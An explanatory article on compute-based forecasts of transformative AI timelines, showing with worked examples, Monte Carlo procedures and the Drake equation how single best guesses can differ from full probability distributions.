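# Point estimates and probability distributions in forecasts of AI timelines and compute requirements

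## What these forecasts estimate, and the two ways to do it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect. A common choice is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters have no earlier arrivals to extrapolate from, so many start with something they can measure, the amount of computation it takes to train an AI system. They estimate how much computation a transformative system would require, how much developers have available today, and how fast that amount grows.

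Forecasters know none of these quantities well. They can use a single best guess for each and calculate a single date, or they can assign probabilities to a range of values for each and calculate a range of dates. The two methods do not always give consistent results.

### The threshold

Forecasters do not always mean the same thing by "transformative AI". According to the research institute Epoch AI, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report sets the threshold at one trained model, many copies of which would together affect the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* looks for systems that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological advance. Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines* sets the threshold at AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that is doubling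 the rate of scientific and technological progress. Other forecasters ask when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs.

These events could happen years apart, so two people who name different dates may not disagree. The events also lack sharp boundaries. Forethought compares approaching one to hiking up into a cloud, where the haze thickens gradually and the hikers can't say afterwards at which step they entered it. In a forecast based on compute, though, the definition matters less than one might expect, because it affects only the estimate of how much computation is enough. Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same estimates under a somewhat different definition.

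### Training compute, and the largest runs of 2026

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, whereas FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a machine's speed. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's database, counts both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the fine-tuning that follows. Training compute usually excludes failed attempts and side experiments, which affects comparisons between models. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but that its whole development probably took more.

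The numbers are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 about 2.1 × 10²⁵, according to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*. The second figure is almost 10,000 times the first, a difference of about four orders of magnitude.

The largest known training run of 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (Info Data, 2026) takes this figure from Epoch AI's estimates and puts it at more than 50 million times the compute used for GPT-1 in 2018. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, so a larger run may exist.

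Info Data describes the two main ways Epoch AI estimates training compute when a developer publishes nothing. The first starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run in seconds, the speed of each chip, and the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. The second starts from the model. For a standard dense network, compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processes in training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

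The hardware method allows a rough check on the figure for Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training used 100,000 graphics processors for 90 to 120 days, which is between 0.8 and 1.0 × 10¹² chip-seconds. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP, each chip would have to sustain about 10¹⁵ operations per second or slightly more. Current data-centre chips can do that, so the two reports are consistent, though this check is too coarse to detect a factor-of-two error.

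Even the starting point of a forecast is therefore uncertain. Epoch AI gives each entry a 90% confidence interval, which Our World in Data lists as a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. The interval for a "likely" figure of 10²⁷ would run from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸.

Such a band can matter a good deal when a question needs a yes-or-no answer. In a public forecasting question, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether any model will reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. If the developer does not disclose the figure, the question is resolved using Epoch AI's central estimate, whatever its confidence grade. Two runs with estimates slightly below and slightly above the threshold would therefore produce opposite answers, although nobody could tell the runs apart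 on the evidence.

### From a requirement to a date

A compute-based timeline has three parts. The compute requirement is the training compute that transformative AI would need with the algorithms of a stated year. The available compute is the amount that a single project can obtain, which grows every year. The crossing date is when the available compute first reaches the requirement. Karnofsky describes the same logic in terms of money, where the forecast date is when AI laboratories can first afford the training run.

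The arithmetic is short. Call the requirement R and the amount available today A, and suppose that the available amount multiplies by the same factor k each year. After t years it stands at A × kᵗ. Set that equal to R, take logarithms to base ten, and the waiting time T in years is

**T = log₁₀(R / A) / log₁₀(k) = G / g**

Here G is the gap between requirement and availability in orders of magnitude, and g is the growth of availability in orders of magnitude per year.

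Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown five-fold a year since 2020, so g is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. If, for illustration, the requirement is 10³⁴ FLOP and 10²⁷ is available, then G is 7 and T is 7 / 0.7 = 10 years, so the crossing date is in late 2036.

Uncertainty about the compute requirement affects the answer more than uncertainty about the growth rate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is four-fold to six-fold, which gives a wait of between 9 and 11.6 years. Each order of magnitude in the requirement changes the wait by 1.4 years, and opinions about the requirement span many orders of magnitude. The central values Cotra considered ran from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, or a wait of 1.4 to 20 years at the same growth rate.

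Those waits leave out progress in algorithms. Better algorithms get the same performance from fewer operations, so a requirement stated for the algorithms of 2020 overstates what a developer would need in 2030. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. The gain has to be applied to both the growth rate and the gap in the formula. Cotra assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years. At two and a half years per doubling, the growth rate g rises from 0.7 to 0.82. Six years of such gains since 2020 have also narrowed the gap from 7 orders of magnitude to about 6.3, so the wait in the example falls from 10 years to 7.7. Correcting only the growth rate would give 8.5 years.

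The formula also assumes that g stays constant, which there is reason to doubt. The largest single run had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as of September 2025 (Grok 4) and nearly 10²⁷ a year later, so the record roughly doubled when the trend would give a factor of five. This is weak evidence, because both figures are estimates and the trend follows the top five models, not just the record holder.

Supply is the more serious worry. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the compute used in frontier training runs is growing five-fold. Unless chip sales grow faster, developers can stay on the trend only by using a larger share of the world's chips for each run or by training for longer, and both have limits. In an older analysis, Epoch AI calculated that the data-centre campuses then under discussion for 2030 would have enough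 power for runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If training runs grow five-fold a year from 10²⁷ FLOP in the autumn of 2026, they will pass the top of that range before the autumn of 2030.

Epoch AI gives several reasons for basing so much of the forecast on compute. Compute has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. Many of the methods that succeeded in the deep learning era were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough compute to run them. Compute had also grown by a factor of about ten billion since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012 (both figures are from 2022).

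The crossing date marks only when someone could afford the training run. Karnofsky points out that a developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task that matters, and any of these could push the real date later. The real date could also be earlier, because AI that falls short of the threshold may still earn money or help researchers make computation cheaper, either of which would raise g.

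### One number or a distribution

A point estimate is a single value for an uncertain quantity. A distributional estimate is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the quantity. For example, a forecaster might consider five values of the compute requirement equally likely, and be certain that 10²⁷ FLOP is available at the end of 2026 and that g is 0.7.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Probability | Gap G | Wait T (years) | Crossing date |
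|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 20% | 1 | 1.4 | 2028 |
| 10³⁰ | 20% | 3 | 4.3 | 2031 |
| 10³² | 20% | 5 | 7.1 | 2034 |
| 10³⁴ | 20% | 7 | 10.0 | 2036 |
| 10³⁶ | 20% | 9 | 12.9 | 2039 |

The median, here 10³² FLOP, is the middle value, with as much probability above it as below. The mean is the average of the values, weighted by their probabilities. It is about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, some two thousand times the median, because the largest value is far larger than the other four combined. The quantity has a 20% chance of being at or below the 20th percentile, here 10²⁸ FLOP, and the median is the 50th percentile. Forecasters often quote an 80% interval, which runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

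If this forecaster uses a point estimate, the crossing date depends on which point they choose. The median requirement gives 2034 and the mean gives 2038, and either could be called a best guess. The distributional estimate uses all five rows. Its median is also 2034, but it includes a one-in-five chance that the crossing comes by 2028 and an equal chance that it does not come until 2039.

Actual forecasts can be much more lopsided. The Forethought essay reproduces a distribution from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of the AI 2027 scenario, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. According to the essay, most people would hear "four years" as "between three and five",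 and would overlook the 10% chance of less than one year and the 10% chance of more than twenty-five. The essay's author has a median of 2038 for the different threshold described earlier, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

That is a case for reporting a distribution, and few forecasters would dispute it. A forecaster can report one without calculating with distributions, by drawing a curve over future years from general judgement. In a compute-based forecast, the forecaster puts distributions on the inputs R, A and k and calculates a distribution for T from them. The result depends on the ranges the forecaster chose, on whether high values of one input tend to go with high values of another, and on whether T = G / g describes the world accurately.

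The same choice between single values and distributions arises whenever someone combines several poorly known quantities. The Drake equation, for example, multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. There are two separate questions: when does replacing single values with distributions change the forecast, and does the change make the forecast better? A large change is not necessarily an improvement, because it can come from a badly chosen range.

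## When multiplying best guesses misleads, and when it does not

Replacing each single value with a distribution sometimes changes a forecast a great deal and sometimes doesn't change it at all. Some calculations give exactly the right answer from single values. *The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2002), a short article for managers, therefore overstates the problem when it claims that using an average for an uncertain quantity always distorts the result.

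### When single values are enough

Two quantities are independent if learning the value of one would not change anyone's estimate of the other. For independent quantities X and Y, the mean of the product equals the product of the means:

**E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]**

Here E stands for the mean. The rule holds for any number of independent factors, whatever their distributions. Suppose a developer will have either 10,000 or 30,000 chips, with equal probability, and will train for either 50 or 150 days, also with equal probability. The means are 20,000 chips and 100 days, which multiply to 2 million chip-days. The four combinations are 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 4.5 million chip-days, and their average is also 2 million.

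Multiplying the medians of independent factors gives the median of their product when each factor is also symmetric on a logarithmic scale. This means that a factor is as likely to be more than ten times its median as less than a tenth of it, and likewise for every other multiple. Two distributions common in this field are symmetric in this way. The lognormal has a logarithm that follows a bell curve, and the log-uniform gives every order of magnitude between its bounds the same probability. The result holds because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, and a sum of independent symmetric quantities is symmetric about the sum of their medians, which is therefore its own median. For example, two independent factors that are log-uniform between 1 and 100 each have a median of 10, and their product has a median of 100.

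The rule for medians also applies to division, because the reciprocal of a log-symmetric quantity is log-symmetric too. But dividing one mean by another generally does not give the mean of the ratio, because the mean of 1/Y is generally larger than 1 divided by the mean of Y. This matters for any forecast that divides by a growth rate.

People who work with these models sometimes get the rule for means wrong. Lonnie Chrisman, for example, wrote that in models that multiply the probabilities of several conditions for an AI catastrophe, greater uncertainty about the factors lowers both the mean and the median of the result. If each factor's range widens around the same mean, the median usually does fall, but the mean of the result stays the same as long as the factors are independent.

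### Best guesses of different kinds

These rules apply only if every best guess is the same kind of number. For a symmetric quantity, the mean, the median and the mode (the most likely value) are equal, so it doesn't matter which one "best guess" refers to. But most quantities in timeline forecasts are skewed, with a long tail of high values, so the three can differ widely.

A log-uniform quantity between 1 and 100 has a median of 10 and a mean of 21.5. Its mode is 1, because the range from 1 to 10 has as much probability as the range from 10 to 100 but is only a tenth as wide. Suppose several forecasters are multiplying three independent factors of this kind and agree completely about all three distributions. One multiplies the medians and gets 1,000. Another multiplies the means and gets about 9,900. A third takes the mean of one factor from a dataset, the median of another from a survey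 and the mode of the last from an expert, and gets 215, which is neither the mean nor the median of the product. Multiplying modes does not generally give the mode of the product either. Here the product of the modes is 1, while the mode of the product is about 7.

Modes are especially misleading when a forecaster adds up the durations of successive steps. For example, five independent steps might each have a lognormal duration with a median of 12 months and a 90% range of roughly 3 to 45 months. The most likely duration of a single step is then a little over 6 months, and adding five of these gives about 2.6 years. The median total is more than six years, because a step can finish only a few months ahead of its most likely time but can overrun by years.

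Mixing modes and medians has also confused reporting on actual forecasts. The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, kept the year 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, although his median had moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. When the group behind the scenario released a new model at the end of 2025, newspapers including *The Guardian* and *The Independent* compared the old mode with the new model's date when every parameter is set to its median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects this comparison. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, so measuring from 2027 overstates the change by a year.

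The same post distinguishes the median arrival date from the arrival date with median parameters, and warns that the two can differ significantly. To get the median arrival date, the group runs the model many times with randomly drawn parameters and finds the date by which arrival has occurred in half the runs. To get the other date, it runs the model once with every parameter set to its median. The two dates would agree if the model were a product of independent log-symmetric factors, but it has feedback loops, so they need not agree.

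A later post from the group, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), includes a simple forecast of when AI will be so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast is based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling of (uplift − 1) every five months. So (uplift − 1) must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. This is an arrival date with median parameters, and it is sensitive to the estimate of today's uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound on today's uplift, which gives 44 months. An uplift of 4, the average in an internal survey at Anthropic, gives 13 months.

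### The chance of passing a threshold

Forecasters often want to know whether a quantity will exceed some limit, or whether an event will happen before some date. A single value falls on one side of that limit or date, so it can only give a probability of 0% or 100%.

In 1997 the US Weather Service forecast that the Red River in North Dakota would crest at 49 feet, and officials in Grand Forks based their flood plans on that figure. According to Savage, the river rose above 50 feet, broke through the dikes and forced 50,000 people from their homes. The forecast was close, but the officials needed to know the probability that the water would top the dikes, and they couldn't work that out from an average alone.

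Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) makes the same point with larger numbers. In its imaginary example, God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The mean is five billion, so someone who knew only the mean would be astonished by an empty sky, even though it has a 50% chance of occurring.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord studied how people use the Drake equation. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparent likelihood of alien civilisations, given so many stars, and the absence of any sign of them. Sandberg and colleagues argue that much of this conflict comes from multiplying point estimates, and they use a toy model to show how.

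In the toy model, the galaxy has 100 billion stars, and the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine unknown factors. Each factor is independent of the others and uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2.

With point estimates, each factor takes its middle value, 0.1. The product is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, so the expected number of civilisations, N, is 100. If these are spread thinly over a vast number of stars, the chance that no star produces one is very nearly e⁻ᴺ, which is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for N = 100. On this calculation an empty galaxy is practically impossible, and observing one is a paradox.

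The alternative, Monte Carlo sampling, draws all nine factors at random from their ranges, calculates the chance of an empty galaxy, and averages the results over many draws. Sandberg and colleagues find a 21.45% chance of an empty galaxy this way. The chance calculated from point estimates was too low by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

Multiplying the best guesses gives the correct mean for N, exactly 100, because the factors are independent. But the median of N is only about 9, even though each factor has a median of 0.1 and multiplying those medians would also give 100. The median of N is lower because a uniform distribution that starts at zero is lopsided on a logarithmic scale. A factor can never be more than twice its median, but it can easily be a fifth or a tenth of it, and this effect accumulates over nine factors. N exceeds 100 in only about 18% of draws, and those draws supply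 about 87% of the mean.

If all nine factors were 0.06, still well inside the range, instead of 0.1, N would fall to 1 and the chance of no civilisations in the galaxy would be 37%.

A better point estimate would not have helped much either. Putting the correct median of about 9 into the same formula gives a chance of roughly 0.015%, more than a thousand times too low. The answer comes almost entirely from the draws in which N is near or below 1, and the number of such draws cannot be inferred from any central value.

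Sandberg and colleagues object that a point estimate implicitly claims complete certainty about a parameter. That is fair, but the 21.45% also depends on an assumption about how wide the ranges are. If each factor were uniform between 0.05 and 0.15, the mean of N would still be 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy would drop below one in a thousand. The toy model shows that point estimates can hide a large probability, but whether they do so in a real case depends on how wide the ranges must be to reflect our actual uncertainty. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the ranges for the actual Drake equation are enormous, and Sandberg's question-and-answer page, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, gives a mean of 27 million civilisations and a median of about 1.

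### Curved functions and the flaw of averages

The toy model's failure is an instance of Jensen's inequality, a general theorem that the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. Suppose a function's input is equally likely to take either of two values. The average of the two outputs lies halfway along the straight line joining the two points on the function's graph. If the graph bends upward (a convex function), that line runs above it, so the average output is higher than the output at the average input. If the graph bends downward (a concave function), the average output is lower. The two are always equal only when the graph is a straight line.

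Savage named this the flaw of averages, and explains in *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta* (2026) that its mathematical name tends to scare people off. The 2002 article describes an invented drug company that sells a perishable antibiotic. Demand averages 5,000 units a month, so the company stocks 5,000. If demand is 4,000 in half the months and 6,000 in the other half, the company sells 4,000 units in a slow month and 5,000 in a busy one. Its average sales are then 4,500, even though its forecast of average demand was correct.

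In the toy model the curved function is e⁻ᴺ, which is convex and very steep near zero. Its average over the possible values of N is 0.2145, while its value at the average N is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Lumina's *Where is everybody?* describes the whole Fermi paradox as a case of the flaw of averages. That is right as long as the flaw refers to converting the expected number of civilisations into a probability, since the expected number itself is correct.

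In a compute-based timeline, the wait is T = G / g, the gap in effective compute divided by its growth rate, so the wait does not change linearly with the growth rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that better algorithms and data cut the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. In orders of magnitude, that is 1.0 a year, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.7. Physical compute currently grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so effective compute grows by 1.7, with a range from 1.0 to 2.4. A gap of six orders of magnitude, measured with today's software, would take 3.5 years to close at the central rate, 6 years at the slow end and 2.5 years at the fast end. Lowering the growth rate by 0.7 therefore adds two and a half years, while raising it by the same amount removes only one, so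 the average wait is longer than the wait at the average growth rate.

### Factors that move together

Everything so far has assumed independent factors. Without that assumption even the rule for means fails, and a correction appears:

**E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)**

The last term, the covariance, is positive if high values of X tend to occur with high values of Y, and negative if they tend to occur with low values of Y.

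Effective compute is a product of this sort, and there is some evidence that physical compute and the gain from better software are linked. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP and including some smaller improvements gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. That figure deserves little trust, because the extension covers five orders of magnitude that nobody tested. But if it is even roughly right, a developer whose compute grows slowly will also see smaller gains from software.

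Correlation between factors can change a forecast substantially. Suppose that physical compute will grow either 10-fold or 1,000-fold, that software will bring a gain of either 10 or 1,000 over the same period, and that the two outcomes for each factor are equally likely. If the factors are independent, the mean increase in effective compute is 505 × 505, or about 255,000-fold, and there is a 25% chance of a millionfold increase. If they always move together, the mean nearly doubles, to about 500,000-fold. The chance of a millionfold increase rises to 50%, and the chance of only a hundredfold increase also rises from 25% to 50%. The best guess for each factor is the same in both cases, so the point estimates don't show the difference. A forecaster who samples each factor separately will also miss it.

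### An uncertain growth rate

A timeline with one uncertain input shows how much of this matters in practice. Suppose that the gap G is exactly six orders of magnitude at the end of 2026 and that only physical compute grows. Its growth rate g is log-uniform between 0.3 and 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, which means compute grows between twofold and sixteenfold each year.

The current trend of 0.7 is inside the range. The slower growth of chip sales and the likely limit on the length of training runs are both reasons to take the lower half seriously. Runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which a longer run makes no economic sense.

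Because T is 6 / g, the wait is also log-uniform, between 5 and 20 years. The table compares the two ways of getting a single figure for it.

| Statistic | Growth rate g | Wait calculated from that g | Same statistic of the wait itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.30 | 20 years | 5 years |
| Median | 0.60 | 10 years | 10 years |
| Mean | 0.65 | 9.2 years | 10.8 years |

Plugging the median growth rate into the formula gives the median wait. With a single uncertain input, this holds for any formula that only rises or only falls as the input increases, because the outcomes keep or exactly reverse their order and the middle one stays in the middle. Plugging in the mean growth rate gives a wait that is a year and a half off the mean wait, because of Jensen's inequality. The mode is useless here because the most likely growth rate gives the longest possible wait, even though the shortest wait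 is the most likely.

So a forecaster who uses the median growth rate and announces a wait of 10 years, to the end of 2036, has the right median. But that single figure leaves out the spread, with a 90% range of 5.4 to 18.7 years, or 2032 to 2045. There is a 24% chance that the crossing comes within 7 years and a 21% chance that it takes more than 15. The chance that it comes within a year either side of the announced date is only about 14%.

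Making the gap uncertain as well changes the centre very little, so sampling is unnecessary here for anyone who wants only a central date. If G is uniform between 3 and 9, independently of g, median inputs still give 10 years, and the true median is about 9.6. The mean remains 10.8 because T = G/g, G and g are independent, and the mean of G is still 6. However, the 90% range widens to between 4 and 22 years.

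Someone who has to plan usually needs more than a single best guess. Forethought divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, giving a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. The median, 2030, falls in the next term, which is also the most likely one. A government that prepared only for that term would neglect the other possibilities, to which Kokotajlo gives a combined 65% chance.

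## How to run a log-uniform Monte Carlo estimate

A forecaster with one or two uncertain inputs can calculate the spread of a result by hand. With more inputs, or inputs whose distributions have different shapes, Monte Carlo sampling is easier. Sandberg and colleagues used it for their nine-factor toy model. The sampling is especially simple when the inputs are log-uniform.

### The procedure

The forecaster first writes an equation for the quantity, here a product of several factors, and chooses a lower bound a and an upper bound b for each factor. The rest is mechanical:

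1. For each factor, draw a random number u, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. Convert u into a value of the factor: x = a × (b/a)ᵘ.
3. Multiply the values together and store the product.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times.
5. Sort the stored products and read off the percentiles.

JCGM (2008), an international committee's guide for measurement laboratories, sets out much the same steps for stating the uncertainty of a measurement. Its version allows any equation and any distribution. In this section's procedure, only the conversion in step 2 is specific to log-uniform factors.

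Suppose a factor lies between 1 and 1,000. Then u = 0 gives 1, u = 0.5 gives 31.6, and u = 1 gives 1,000. The bottom third of u values gives results between 1 and 10, the middle third between 10 and 100, and the top third between 100 and 1,000, so each order of magnitude comes up equally often.

The probability density of a log-uniform quantity is

**f(x) = 1 / (x ln(b/a)), for x between a and b**

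where ln is the natural logarithm. At ten times the value the density is a tenth as high, but the next order of magnitude is also ten times as wide, so the two effects cancel. The chance that the quantity is below x is ln(x/a) / ln(b/a). Setting this equal to u and solving for x gives the formula in step 2, and setting it equal to one half gives the median:

**median = √(ab)**

To get the mean, multiply the density by x and add up over the range. The x cancels, which leaves a constant height of 1/ln(b/a) over a width of b − a:

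**mean = (b − a) / ln(b/a)**

For the factor between 1 and 1,000, the median is 31.6 and the mean is about 145 (999 / 6.91). The ratio of mean to median grows quickly as the range widens, and over ten orders of magnitude it exceeds 4,000.

In pseudocode, the whole calculation looks like this:

```
repeat M times:
    total = 0
    for each factor with bounds a and b:
        u = random number between 0 and 1
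        total = total + log10(a) + u * (log10(b) - log10(a))
    store total

sort the stored totals
median       = 10 ^ (total halfway along the list)
90% interval = 10 ^ (totals 5% and 95% of the way along)
mean         = average of 10 ^ total
```

The code adds logarithms instead of multiplying the values, which gives the same answer, keeps the numbers within the range a computer can store, and makes the results easier to plot. The documentation for SciPy, a Python library with a ready-made log-uniform sampler, includes a histogram showing that the equal probabilities are visible only on a logarithmic axis.

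### Why each order of magnitude gets equal weight

*Log Uniform Law*, a page in the manual for Uranie, the French atomic energy commission's statistics software, describes the log-uniform distribution as well suited to quantities that vary over a very wide range. An ordinary uniform distribution does badly with such quantities. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a computation runs at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. If they make the rate uniform, there is a 90% chance that it exceeds 10¹⁶, because nine tenths of the range lies above that value. If they instead make the time per operation uniform, which describes the same ignorance equally well, there is a 90% chance that the rate is below 10¹⁴.

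The log-uniform distribution avoids this problem. If the rate is log-uniform, so is the time per operation, and each order of magnitude has a 25% chance whichever of the two quantities the forecaster uses.

In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), the physicist Edwin Jaynes gave a more general argument. He considered two observers who measure the rate of the same random process with watches that run at different speeds. Neither knows anything about how fast the process is. Jaynes argued that because they know the same things, they should assign the same probabilities to the number each will write down.

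Suppose the second watch runs ten times as fast as the first. A rate that the first observer records as 50 per second is then 5 per second to the second observer. The second observer's range from 1 to 10 is the first observer's range from 10 to 100, and both observers must give "between 1 and 10" the same probability in their own units. So the first observer must consider 10 to 100 as likely as 1 to 10. The same reasoning works for any other ratio of speeds, and only a density proportional to 1/x satisfies it. Jaynes pointed out that with any other density, a change of time scale would change the form of the distribution, which would mean the observer already knew something about the scale.

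Taken literally, the argument gives every order of magnitude the same probability, but there are infinitely many of them, so the probabilities cannot add up to 100%. Cutting the density off at a and b solves this and produces the log-uniform distribution. But the argument does not help a forecaster choose a and b, and a forecaster who can name them is no longer completely ignorant of the scale.

### The Drake equation with distributions

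Researchers used Monte Carlo methods in the search for alien civilisations before 2018. Forgan's *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence* (2008) simulated the galaxy star by star and drew several of the biological inputs from bell curves. Sandberg and colleagues kept the simple product of seven factors and used much wider distributions. The medians and means below follow from the distributions they chose.

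| Factor | Distribution | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | Log-uniform, 1 to 100 | 10 | 21.5 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Habitable planets per system with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Fraction of those planets with life | Calculated from a lognormal rate | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Fraction of those that develop intelligence | Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 | 0.032 | 0.14 |
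| Fraction of those that are detectable | Log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Years for which a civilisation is detectable | Log-uniform, 100 to 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁸ |

Some of these ranges are wider than they need to be. Astronomers know the star formation rate to within about one order of magnitude, but the table's range spans two. The range for intelligence is narrower than Sandberg and colleagues think the science justifies, because they made the conservative choice to take it from published estimates.

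The origin of life needs a different treatment. Sandberg and colleagues modelled it as a chemical accident that happens at some rate per unit of volume and time, wherever a planet has suitable chemistry. If the expected number of such accidents over a planet's habitable lifetime is r, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ʳ. The available time is uncertain by about 3 orders of magnitude and the available volume by at least 20, since life might need a whole ocean or only a thin film in a warm spot. The rate is even more uncertain. If life requires many parts to come together in the right order by chance, the rate falls exponentially with the number of parts, so moderate uncertainty about that number makes the rate enormously uncertain.

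Sandberg and colleagues estimated that r is uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude in total. They represented this uncertainty with a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so the range within two standard deviations of the median spans 200. They set the median at one origin of life per planet, a high rate that makes their conclusion harder to reach.

The resulting distribution for N, the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy, has a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32 (Sandberg's question-and-answer page rounds the median to 1). There is a 52% chance that N is less than one, and a 38% chance that it is below 10⁻¹⁰, low enough to make us alone in the observable universe. A galaxy with N = 0.9 may well contain a civilisation, so the chance that N is less than one is not exactly the chance that the galaxy is empty. Sandberg and colleagues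 checked the difference for one of their distributions and found that it was about one percentage point.

A reader can check the mean by hand. Because the factors are independent, multiplying the means in the table gives the overall mean, about 28 million. Multiplying the medians gives about 2,000 civilisations, thousands of times the true median of 0.32. Multiplying medians works only if every factor is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, and the fraction of planets with life is extremely lopsided, because it can never exceed 1 but its lower tail runs past 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

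That factor accounts for most of the result. If life arose on every habitable planet, the other six factors would give a median of about 3,200 civilisations and about a 10% chance of fewer than one. When Sandberg and colleagues instead set the other six to the most optimistic values in the literature, with no uncertainty, they still found a 41% chance of fewer than one.

The 52% is close to a half because Sandberg and colleagues put the median of r at one per planet, so half the draws fall below that. The lognormal is so wide that most of those draws are too low for any plausible number of stars to compensate. Moving the median up by ten orders of magnitude would lower the 52% only to about 45%. Cutting the standard deviation from 50 orders of magnitude to 5 would lower it to about 31%, which is still far too high for an empty sky to be a paradox.

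The conclusion holds under large changes to the inputs, but the exact percentage means little. Sandberg acknowledges that the distribution is a caricature. Its upper half includes worlds where life appears within minutes in any puddle of suitable chemicals, and he doubts anybody believes that.

### Resampling published guesses

Sandberg and colleagues also ran a version that did not depend on their own judgement about ranges. They collected dozens of published estimates of N, which run from 0.0003 to 100 million, and split each into its seven factors. To make each new estimate, they picked a published value for each factor at random and multiplied the seven values together. One estimate might combine one astronomer's star formation rate with another's guess about how often intelligence evolves.

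The mean of these synthetic estimates is 53 million and the median is 100. The chance that N is below one is 30%, with a confidence interval of 27% to 52%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is 10%. By contrast, 64% of the original estimates of N are above 100, a level at which an empty galaxy is practically impossible.

Picking each factor separately matters because authors tend to be optimistic or pessimistic about every factor at once, and separate picks remove that correlation. The method also treats disagreement between authors as uncertainty, which is questionable when most of them share the same assumptions. For the fraction of planets with life, five published values lie between 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻⁵, and all the others are between 0.001 and 1. Sandberg and colleagues accept that the literature is probably overconfident and too optimistic, but argue that even this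 range of opinion leaves a substantial chance of an empty galaxy.

### Adding an observation

Neither calculation uses the fact that nobody has detected any aliens. Sandberg and colleagues added it with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. In a Monte Carlo calculation, this means weighting each draw by the probability that it would have produced the observation, then computing percentiles from the weighted draws.

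The effect depends on the observation. Seeing no civilisation around 1,000 nearby stars raises the 52% only to 53%. Seeing that no civilisation has ever permanently settled our part of the galaxy raises the 52% to 99.6%, though calculating this requires a model of how civilisations spread.

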